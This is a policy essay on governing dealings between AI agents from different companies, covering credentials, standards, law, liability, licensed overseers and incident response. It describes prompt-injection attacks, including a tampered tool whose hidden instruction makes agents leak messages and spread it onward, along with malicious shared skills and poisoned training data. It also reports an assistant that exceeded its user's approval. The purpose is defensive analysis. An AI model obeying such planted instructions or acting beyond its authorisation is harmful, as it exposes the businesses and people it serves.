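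Website certificates offer a precedent for limiting how long agents' credentials last. Browsers never found a fully reliable way to tell whether an authority had cancelled a certificate, so in 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce certificates' maximum lifetime in stages to 47 days by 2029. Agents' credentials will probably need much shorter limits because agents can spend money.

Subagents make it harder to cancel an agent's permission. OAuth can show that one party acts for another, but according to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, this doesn't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to B and B then calls on C. OAuth's token exchange standard can list the earlier parties in such a chain, but it bars services from considering them when deciding whether to grant access. If the shopper cancels A's permission, C may still hold a separate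 token that works.

Checking each token separately can also miss total spending. Suppose the agent asks two subagents to look for boots and gives each the full $150 limit. If both buy a pair, the shopper could spend up to $300 even though neither subagent exceeded its limit. A card issuer that capped total spending at $150 would decline the second purchase if it exceeded the cap, because the issuer sees both payments.

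Asking the shopper to approve every step would prevent some of these mistakes, but NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It mentions one alternative, approved "flight plans," which are sets of actions a person agrees to before the agent begins. The shopper could then give her full attention to a single decision about the boots.

### What an agent's identity reveals about its owner

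The more reliably a shop can trace an agent to a person, the more it can learn about that person. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show that she visited several airlines' websites, but the agent's instructions could reveal her medical condition, her budget and her plan to leave her job.

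No single company needs all of this, but if every service sees the same identifier, the services or a data broker can combine what they know. Flanagan worries that the information people exchange to establish trust in an agent could allow this even when the identifier names only the software.

One remedy is to give the agent a different identifier for each service, which OpenID's login standard already allows. The airline and the clinic would each recognise a returning customer, but they couldn't match their records by comparing identifiers. A shop could also receive proof that the shopper is over 18 without learning her date of birth.

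This protects cheats as well. If a marketplace expels an agent's owner, it can't warn other marketplaces, because it knows the owner only by an identifier that nobody else uses. Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which a trusted body would give each person one identifier per marketplace, using a cryptographic method that lets it sign the identifier without seeing it. A cheat couldn't return to the same marketplace under a new name, and the marketplaces couldn't link their records. But the cheat could still join every other marketplace with a clean record, and somebody would have to make sure nobody signed up twice.

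It seems reasonable for identification requirements to depend on the stakes. A person comparing prices should rarely have to identify herself. A company whose agent offers to sell $10,000 worth of servers has a much weaker claim to anonymity, because a buyer who pays and receives nothing needs to know whom to sue.

### Who writes which standard

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than the number of new groups might suggest. The IETF mostly handles how software communicates and how its identity is verified. Its groups include OAuth, Web Bot Auth, and one on identifying programs that run across several systems.

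The W3C develops standards for web pages and browsers. One of its community groups is developing WebMCP, which would let a page offer functions such as "add to basket" directly to an agent, so the agent needn't work out which button to press from a screenshot. Community groups are open to anyone, and their work doesn't automatically become a W3C standard. The W3C also maintains a format for signed digital statements, such as proof of age.

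The IETF's AIPREF project shows how narrow a standard can be. It lets publishers state whether AI companies may use their articles for purposes such as training. It doesn't identify the software that collects the articles or check whether anyone obeys. Web Bot Auth can help identify that software, but publishers still have to block any that ignores their preferences. They may also never find out what happened to an article after an AI company copied it.

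NIST launched its programme on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative supports industry-led standards, community-developed open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It also aims to secure American dominance in AI, which may make other countries warier of adopting its results. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will produce voluntary guidelines, so the initiative itself gives it no power to penalise anyone.

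Work on agent identity has gone furthest. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February concept paper on the subject received more than 600 formal responses. The August post drew on these responses and recommends giving each agent narrow, short-lived permissions and its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out design principles for the systems that manage agents' identities.

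This should help companies control their own agents. It will do less for a shop that meets a stranger's agent, because the project NIST proposed in February doesn't aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes. NIST may cover those agents later. Starting with agents inside a company is sensible, since companies can put the advice into practice without waiting for anyone else, but it leaves the hardest cases until last.

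### One standard or several

One reason to adopt a common standard is that it reduces the number of connections companies have to build. If 20 kinds of agent each need a custom connection to 500 shops, that takes 20 × 500 = 10,000 connections. With one shared format, each agent maker and each shop builds one, for a total of 520. Shared formats help small companies most, because large companies can afford to build more connections.

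Online checkout by AI agents does not yet have one standard format. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google and the shop software company Shopify announced the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. A small shop may have to support both or lose some customers. Supporting both can also create security gaps if the shop maintains one connection carefully and neglects the other. Competing protocols do sometimes merge, as when IBM merged its own protocol for communication between agents into A2A in 2025.

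A single standard can lock everyone into its early mistakes. Email's designers included no way to check who had sent a message, and mail companies have spent decades working around that. MCP's first version, in November 2024, had no standard way for a server to check whether an agent had permission to use it. Its maintainers were able to add one the following March partly because the protocol was still young.

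Interoperable Context, a group formed in December 2026, concentrates on the separate problem of customers being locked in to one company. OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, published the group's founding letter. The companies want customers to be able to switch agents without rebuilding their instructions, documents and skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks). They commit to supporting existing standards such as MCP and to developing new ones where none exist.

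The letter sets no safety rules and no penalties for members that break its commitments. It also exempts conversation histories, memories and personalisation, which users and platforms may expect to stay private within one agent. There are good privacy reasons for this exception, but a customer may find it hard to leave an agent that has two years of memories about how she works.

Portability can also spread harm. In early 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public site where OpenClaw users share them, and found 341 malicious ones. Many listed malware as a prerequisite for users to install. If every agent can use the same skills, an attacker has to write a malicious one only once. A signature would show who published a skill, but somebody would still need to inspect its contents.

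It would be reasonable for shops to share a small number of formats for identity and cancellation but set their own rules about conduct. If each shop invents its own signature scheme, honest agents can't identify themselves to most shops. But the same agent can deal with a shop that requires a cooling-off period and one that refuses to offer it. The shared formats also need a planned way to replace weak parts, or attackers will exploit those parts for years.

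### Enforcing a standard that nobody has to adopt

A standards body can publish a rule but usually can't punish anyone who ignores it. Enforcement comes from whoever controls something that others need. For example, methods for authenticating an email's sender had existed for years, but many companies hadn't adopted them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require them from bulk senders. Google applied its stricter rules to anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, and later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages.

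Google also told bulk senders to keep the share of their messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%. With authentication alone, spammers could still have sent signed spam. The complaint limit addressed senders' conduct, and it worked without a definition of spam that software could apply because recipients decided what counted as spam. Authentication made the limit enforceable because Google could tell who had sent the messages people reported.

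A marketplace could combine the two in the same way by admitting only agents with signed identities and suspending those whose sales led to too many disputes. That would eventually catch a sales agent that kept calling leaky boots waterproof, even if every message had the right format. The marketplace would need to guard against false complaints from rivals, perhaps by counting only complaints from buyers. The dispute limit also wouldn't protect the first few buyers.

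Several companies can enforce standards on agents. Visa can decline to approve an agent, and a marketplace can refuse unsigned requests. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can make it easy for their owners to block agents that don't identify themselves. It can do this much faster than 500 shops could agree on a policy. But a company that enforces a standard may also decide in practice who counts as compliant. An agent maker could follow the published standard and still lose most of its business if Cloudflare or Visa wrongly rejected it.

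Governments can make a voluntary standard binding without passing a new law by writing it into their own contracts. American defence contracts already require contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard. A government could buy only agents that identify themselves and use short-lived permissions, and suppliers would probably build these features into the versions they sell to other customers.

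These measures can't constrain an agent whose owner wants nothing from the enforcer, such as someone who plants false instructions on a public forum that doesn't check signatures.

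## Public rules, liability and licensed private overseers

A state can prosecute someone who plants false instructions on a public forum, even if that person has never signed a contract or sold anything, because people have to obey the law whether or not they agreed to it.

### What a state can do that companies can't

A state can bind companies that would rather stay out. In the illustration with ten platforms, adopting a guardrail left each platform 3 worse off whatever the others did, so nobody adopted it. If platforms that refused faced an expected fine of more than 3, each would do better by adopting, without having to wait for the others.

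A state can also demand evidence. Members of a private scheme can promise to share their logs, but if half of an interaction took place on a non-member's servers, the scheme's investigators can get those records only if that company agrees. A court can order the company to hand them over, even when they show that it was at fault.

People who aren't party to any agreement probably need the state most. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that someone's AI assistant had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the country's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the user hadn't explicitly approved this and the agent couldn't undo it. The other customer had no contract with the user or the assistant's maker, so if she had lost something worth suing over, she would have needed a court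 to make a stranger pay for it.

These are good reasons to give the state a role, but they don't show that it should write every rule. Reid and colleagues find coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close, but they make no policy recommendations, and a government might fill those gaps badly.

### Expertise, speed, borders and political control

Governments usually know less about agents than the companies that make them. They can hire experts, as the UK did for AISI. But AISI's test agents acted against real people, so hiring experts doesn't guarantee competence. A typical consumer protection office doesn't have staff comparable to AISI's.

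New laws also take a long time. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and planned to apply most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the main group of these rules will now start in December 2027, when OpenClaw will be about two years old. However, courts can apply existing laws to new technology without waiting for an AI statute, for example to decide whether a company has to pay for what its agent ordered.

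Public rules and court judgments are harder to enforce across borders. A shopper in Brisbane may use an agent on a server in Virginia to buy from a seller in Shenzhen. If the seller has no assets in Australia, an Australian judgment may be of little use. Governments of large markets can regulate foreign companies that want local customers, and the EU's AI Act covers some companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. But governments still can't enforce these rules against an anonymous operator who wants no customers.

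Finally, a government could use its power over agents for political ends. If every agent had to report suspicious dealings to the authorities, they could count buying a banned book as suspicious. China's 2023 measures on generative AI put a duty to uphold "core socialist values" in the same article as duties to prevent discrimination and protect privacy. Independent courts, published rules and enforcement shared among several public bodies reduce this danger, but only where those bodies can defy the government.

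Surveys suggest that many people share this distrust without preferring companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet 58% worried that regulation wouldn't go far enough, and only 21% that it would go too far. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, but only 44% of Americans did. Pew didn't ask about agents or have people choose between a state, a company and a standards body, so its results can't settle who should govern agents' dealings.

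### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act binds companies, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. It doesn't define agents, but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them.

A company's duties depend on its role. A model provider, such as OpenAI, supplies the model. A system provider builds an agent on that model and puts it on the market. A deployer uses the agent in its work. One company can have all three roles.

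| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful manipulation of people | System providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Document the model for companies that build on it | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers of the most powerful models | 2 August 2025 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | System providers | 2 August 2026 |
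| Meet high-risk rules in listed areas, such as hiring and essential services | Mainly system providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys | Mainly system providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. The provider of a model that is good at running agents may therefore have extra duties, including some that concern how agents use the model.

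Buying servers isn't on the high-risk list, so most of the Act's detailed requirements would not apply to the procurement agent. A bank's agent that assesses people's loan applications would be high-risk. From December 2027, its provider will have to build in logging and human oversight. The bank will have to monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Now suppose an applicant uses her own agent to deal with the bank's. The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with the companies that supply its components, but the applicant's agent isn't a component. The Act doesn't clearly require anyone to test the two agents together or combine their logs. The applicant isn't a deployer under the Act, because it excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The bank and the provider of its agent could therefore comply fully without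 knowing how that agent behaves with hers.

The duty to disclose AI has a similar gap. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide, *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, explains that the duty applies to direct interaction with people, so it doesn't cover an agent that only talks to another machine. The ban on manipulation is also written to protect people. If a sales agent tricks a buyer's agent, a court might find that it manipulated the buyer through her software, but this isn't obvious from the text.

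Commission guidance can clarify these points but can't create a duty that the Act lacks. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the guidelines as not strictly binding but likely to influence regulators. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

### Rules and advice in other countries

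IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, deals more directly with agents from different organisations in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It warns that rival companies' pricing agents could settle on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude, and that agents become harder to test once they cross company boundaries. Its main answer is that the organisation that deploys an agent stays accountable for it and should use contracts to divide duties with its suppliers.

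An example in the framework shows how an owner can match controls to the stakes. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests. The agent closes about 60% of them without an engineer, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. This is a sensible way to run one's own agent, but neither this method nor a contract with a supplier gives an owner control over a stranger's agent.

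Singapore's framework for agentic AI is not binding, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court might also use the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give stricter advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, refusing agents that aren't in a trusted registry, and having a person approve high-stakes actions. None of this is binding. An organisation can easily keep a registry of its own agents, but companies that don't know each other would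 have to agree on who runs a shared one.

China's broader laws on generative AI include binding rules that can apply to agents. Under the 2023 measures, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China are responsible for the content it produces. They must also act against users who break the law with it, for example by suspending their accounts. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. But the 2023 measures exclude companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they probably wouldn't cover a procurement agent that a company built for its own use.

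The United States leaves most dealings between agents to general law and voluntary guidance, including NIST's. But Illinois recently became the third state, after California and New York, to impose binding transparency, safety and reporting duties on the largest developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). These laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so they would do little for a company whose agent bought the wrong servers.

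### Who pays for the servers?

In the purchase above the limit, suppose the agent ordered servers for $15,000 after the buyer had lowered its limit to $10,000.

The buyer would probably have to honour the order. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. If a human employee had placed the order, the buyer would usually be bound until the supplier had reason to know that the employee's authority had changed. American law doesn't generally treat software as a legal agent, so a court would be more likely to reach much the same result by treating the order as the buyer's own act.

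The buyer may lose far less than $15,000. If it refuses the servers and the supplier spends $300 finding another customer, who pays $13,500, the supplier can claim about $1,800. If the supplier had enough servers to make both sales, it might claim the lost profit instead.

| Party | When it would bear the loss | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | In the ordinary case | The order counts as the buyer's own |
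| Seller | If it knew, or should have known, that the limit was $10,000 | It couldn't reasonably rely on the order |
| Marketplace | If it promised to check limits and didn't, or cancelled a valid sale without the right to | Breach of its own terms |
| Model developer | Rarely, for instance if it had promised that its model would obey limits and the model ignored one | Breach of contract, often with a cap on damages |

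A marketplace that cancels mistaken trades can be liable for breach of contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided such a case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. The court held that this broke Quoine's contract, because its terms made completed trades irreversible. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes down in advance how it will respond to each offer.

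The buyer would have a weak case against the model developer, because it's hard to call a model defective when it never received the new limit. American negligence law also usually denies compensation for a purely financial loss. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so it wouldn't help a company that bought too many servers.

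An attack would make blame harder to trace. The Five Eyes agencies describe a procurement agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The supplier could probably still hold the company to an order that looked genuine. The company could sue the tool's maker, but it would have to prove that the tool was at fault, and the evidence might be spread across several firms' records.

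### How liability decides who builds the guardrail

Companies have more reason to prevent losses that they will have to pay for. Suppose one server order in 1,000 goes wrong in this way and costs $1,800, an average of $1.80 per order. These figures are invented, as are the costs of the two guardrails:

- The buyer can recheck its agent's limit before each order. This costs 10 cents and prevents nearly all of the mistakes.
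- The marketplace can add a confirmation step. This costs 50 cents and prevents half of them, because some agents confirm the old limit.

If the buyer bears the loss, it will spend 10 cents per order on guardrails to prevent almost $1.80 in losses. If the marketplace bears it, the marketplace will spend 50 cents to prevent 90 cents in losses, and the buyer will have little reason to recheck anything. Guardrails and mistakes together will then cost $1.40 per order instead of about 10 cents, so the law should leave this loss with the buyer. The marketplace should bear more of the loss from hidden instructions in product listings, because it could probably remove them much more cheaply than thousands of buyers could defend against them.

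Making the developer pay would achieve less in the server case. The developer can't see the buyer's limit, so it would mostly raise prices or train models to ask for approval more often, even from customers whose limits never change.

A small change in the law can also encourage a particular guardrail. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can sometimes cancel the deal if the software gave her no chance to correct the mistake. This gives shops a reason to show customers their order before they pay. The rule protects individuals, so it doesn't clearly apply when two companies' agents deal with each other. If a legislature extended it to them, marketplaces would have a legal reason to add a useful confirmation step, and the legislature wouldn't have to design one.

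Liability works badly when nobody can find the agent's owner, when the owner can't pay, or when each victim loses too little to sue. It also comes too late for a disaster. Compulsory insurance would help when owners can't pay, and insurers might refuse to cover agents without basic controls. But insurers have little reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another way to combine public authority with private expertise in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what companies have to achieve, and private overseers compete to find the best way of making sure that they do. Companies can choose their overseer but can't go without one. It works roughly like this:

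1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private overseers that show they have a credible way to achieve it.
3. Every company covered by the law has to buy oversight from one of them.
4. The overseer writes detailed requirements for its clients, inspects them and enforces its rules.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of overseers that fail.

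Hadfield and Clark's scheme could work for marketplaces of agents, though they did not design it for them. A government might require that no more than one agent order in 10,000 exceed the limit the agent's owner had recorded. One overseer might require marketplaces to get fresh confirmation of every limit, while another might analyse orders for suspicious patterns and hold back only a few. If the second method worked as well and delayed fewer sales, marketplaces would switch to it, and legislators would not need to understand either method.

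Licensing private overseers partly solves the problems of expertise and speed. Overseers can pay staff more than a government can, and they can update a test without waiting for a new law. An overseer could also get licences in several countries, so a marketplace wouldn't need a separate inspection in each. But each government would have to keep its power to withdraw the licence, or companies could look for the least demanding country.

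When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different overseers, someone still has to be responsible for the deal between them. Each overseer could approve its own agent without either overseer testing the two together. The government could prevent this by making the marketplace's overseer responsible for the result of each sale, regardless of who oversees the agents.

### Would overseers compete to be lenient?

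A company that can choose its overseer may choose the one that finds the fewest problems. Credit rating agencies had an incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved badly wrong.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly chose some of the factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

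This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who picks and pays them, though chimney emissions are easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model. Random assignment removes the pressure to please clients, but also much of the competition that was supposed to produce better oversight in regulatory markets. A compromise would let companies choose their overseer while the government assigned a different one at random to recheck some of the work.

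Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to license overseers, watch their results and shut out those that fail. The threat of being shut out is strong when results are easy to see. A government could count unauthorised orders every month, but a catastrophe might not happen for years, and until then a lenient overseer would look as good as a strict one.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how to pay overseers when they and the companies they watch adapt to each other. Paying overseers only when they caught a company behaving unsafely tended to fail, because companies behaved well when watched closely, so the overseers earned nothing and stopped investing in better methods. The paper recommends paying overseers by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. The government can do this only if it sometimes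 finds out what they missed, so it would need some expertise of its own.

A related danger is capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Their staff may hope to work for a developer later, and their clients may lobby for weak outcomes in the first place. Adding overseers doesn't help if they all depend on the same few clients. An overseer whose only client is a large developer can't risk losing it, whereas one with 200 marketplaces as clients could lose one and stay in business.

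### American bills on independent verification

American legislators call licensed overseers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Several of their laws and bills borrow parts of the idea, but few would require anyone to hire an IVO:

- Illinois has the strictest law in force or about to take effect. It requires large developers to get an independent audit every year, though it doesn't set up a market of licensed overseers. Most of the law applies from 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement comes later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).
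- California passed a voluntary scheme in September 2026. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how it will designate IVOs, and no company has to hire one. Another new law creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.
- Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would work, as DLA Piper (2026) notes.
- Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme, according to Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs.

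California lets an IVO charge market-rate fees to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result, so the company can't offer more for a favorable one. An IVO that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The law also makes a completed audit relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. That's a good balance, because an audit can count in a company's favor while victims can still show that it missed something.

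Congress is considering a stronger version. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. An AI safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their plan as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

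The bill would have the Commerce Department license IVOs. A developer would have to hire one if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO would get access to unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems. The department could order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, much like the rechecks in Gujarat.

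The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had not carried it out. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems they find, which should offset some of the pressure to please clients.

The outcome that IVOs have to check is less satisfactory. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Private overseers can't determine by measurement how many lives an economic benefit is worth, so they would be making a decision that Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to the government. The department could narrow the overseers' discretion when it writes the detailed rules.

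The bill had not become law by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Even if it passes, the FRONTIER Act will do little about ordinary dealings between agents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If 100,000 server orders went wrong at $1,800 each, the total would be $180 million, well below that threshold. The bill would also place overseers inside the largest model developers, which couldn't see the buyer's limit. To prevent that kind of mistake, a legislature would have to require oversight of marketplaces and the companies that run agents, and set an outcome for deals between agents.

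## Who can detect and stop a failure that crosses platforms?

An overseer that reports every six months can check whether a company follows its rules, but it can't stop an attack that spreads in an afternoon. Stopping one takes live information, a shutoff switch and the legal right to use it. A regulator may have the legal right but lack live information. A marketplace may have all three, but only on its own site.

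### One hidden instruction, three small anomalies

Suppose a freight company's agent looks up prices with a tool on a public server that volunteers maintain. An attacker alters the tool to hide an instruction in its answers. Any agent that obeys the instruction sends its recent messages to an outside address and repeats the instruction in its next message to another company. The freight agent obeys while it is dealing with agents at a retailer, an insurer and a hospital supplier.

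A failure that crosses platforms may look minor to each organisation it reaches. A retailer's network log might show one connection to an unfamiliar address, someone at an insurer might notice an oddly worded line in a claims summary, and a hospital supplier's agent might open a few more customer records than usual. None of this would normally justify stopping work. Reid and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which each organisation sees what looks like "a small local anomaly". They warn that within hours the instructions behind these anomalies may be running at companies with no connection to the platform where they started.

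| Party | What it can observe | What it can probably share | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company | Its agent's messages and the tool's answers | The hidden text and the outside address | Its own agent |
| Retailer, insurer and hospital supplier | One anomaly each | The same, once they find it | Their own agents and their dealings with the freight company |
| Volunteers who run the tool server | The altered tool and who requested it | The altered code | The tool, for anyone who gets it from them |
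| Model developer | Text that passes through its own servers | The attack's wording, without customers' messages | Accounts on its servers, but not downloaded models |
| Marketplace, if the agents met on one | Messages and deals on its site | Whatever its terms and privacy law allow | Access to its site |
| State cyber agency | Whatever others report | Public and private warnings | Usually only government systems |

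The developer might have the best view, because it could search for the hidden text across all its customers. But if the companies use models from different developers, each developer sees only part of the chain, and some customers' contracts may forbid the search.

The law probably allows more sharing than cautious companies would attempt. The hidden text and the outside address identify the attack but reveal little about anyone's customers. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they shared such details and removed unrelated personal information. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies can't treat the protection as permanent. European data protection law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data if the processing is strictly necessary.

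Full transcripts would best show how the instruction worked, but they are harder to share because they may contain a hospital's orders or a customer's insurance claim. The American law was written for security threats, so it may not protect a company that reports something else, such as several sellers' agents raising prices together.

### Comparing notes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, separates incident reporting from incident response. Reporting means formally notifying an authority after an incident, while response means containing it as it happens and sharing information among everyone affected. For example, a freight company could file a perfect report with a regulator a week later without having helped the hospital supplier.

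Reid and colleagues suggest that members of a shared scheme should have to report incidents to one another. A marketplace or an industry body could run the reporting, but companies dislike admitting mistakes. They would also need to agree on what to report, because warnings come too late if companies report only confirmed incidents, and nobody can read all the reports if they include every anomaly.

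Automatically matching anomalies across the three companies would help a lot. Suppose 100,000 outside agents deal with all three, and each company's monitor wrongly flags 1% of them every day. Each company gets 1,000 false alerts a day, too many to investigate properly. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three monitors wrongly flag a given agent on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With 100,000 agents, that would happen about once every ten days, so it is worth making a phone call whenever all three flag the same agent.

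These numbers are invented, and real errors are often not independent. An update to a popular model could set off all three monitors at once by changing how thousands of agents write. The companies also have to know they are dealing with the same agent, which is hard if it uses a separate identifier at each company for privacy.

Matching also works only while one agent is the source. Once the retailer's agent passes the instruction on, the next company will flag the retailer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring a graph of the interactions between agents, in which each agent is a point and each message is an arrow from sender to receiver. An investigator could follow the arrows back from every suspicious agent until the paths met at the freight company, and then find the altered tool.

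Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly want the graph to help detect a different danger. They think a network of specialised agents could together gain abilities that none of its members has, and that a tightly connected cluster might be an early sign. Spotting such a cluster is harder than tracing a bad instruction, because nobody knows exactly what it would look like. Agents can also copy themselves, create subagents or disappear, so the points in the graph keep changing. The paper's proposal is meant for large future networks, and it reports no experiment.

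A marketplace could draw this graph for its own site. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open web no platform sits between the agents, so nobody can see enough to draw it. Companies could each contribute their part, but they would need compatible logs. Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs that record prompts and tool calls as well as results.

A state can gain a view across platforms by requiring companies to report data. German law makes petrol stations report price changes almost immediately to the competition authority, which passes them on to price comparison services. Reid and colleagues cite a study of these stations, which found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three stations after they adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit way to communicate, so reading each station's messages would have revealed nothing. A similar duty to report agents'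 private messages would be far more intrusive, because prices are simple, public numbers.

### Revocation, rollback and circuit breakers

Once investigators find the freight company's agent, whoever issued its credentials can revoke them. Tomašev and colleagues also propose freezing any deposit the agent had made and flagging its past transactions for review. Revocation would stop the freight agent wherever others check its credentials, but it wouldn't stop the retailer's agent, which has already read the instruction and has its own valid credentials. Someone therefore has to trace every agent that received the instruction and every job those agents delegated.

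Rollback means restoring an earlier, clean state. The volunteers could restore the old version of the tool within minutes if they kept a signed copy. Some tools may have nobody to do this. Reid and colleagues cite AISI research in which signs of AI authorship on tool servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. They worry about directories that agents fill and no one reviews.

Restoring the tool also doesn't remove the instruction from agents' memories or bring back the stolen messages. If the retailer restores its records from noon and the insurer from two o'clock, their accounts of the same deal may no longer match. The companies would need to agree in advance on restore points and on who pays for cancelled orders. Rollback is even harder if the attack reaches a model's training data. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, poisoned training data planted a hidden weakness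 that survived later training and leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time.

A circuit breaker automatically slows or stops activity when a measurement passes a threshold. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests watching for sudden rises in transactions between agents, or for one group taking an unusual share of computing power. The first response might be to limit how fast a few agents can act, and the last would be to pause all non-essential activity. Normal activity would resume after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The paper argues that such rules have to be in place beforehand because people often can't supervise agents in real time.

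A marketplace can run a circuit breaker on its own site, but circuit breakers are better suited to message floods and crashes than to theft that is hard to notice. A circuit breaker would do little about the hidden instruction because the freight company's agent sends only a normal number of messages.

### Inside one company and between companies

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job that runs a model on the company's research infrastructure. The system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is also designed to stop the models if it fails. That is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and money.

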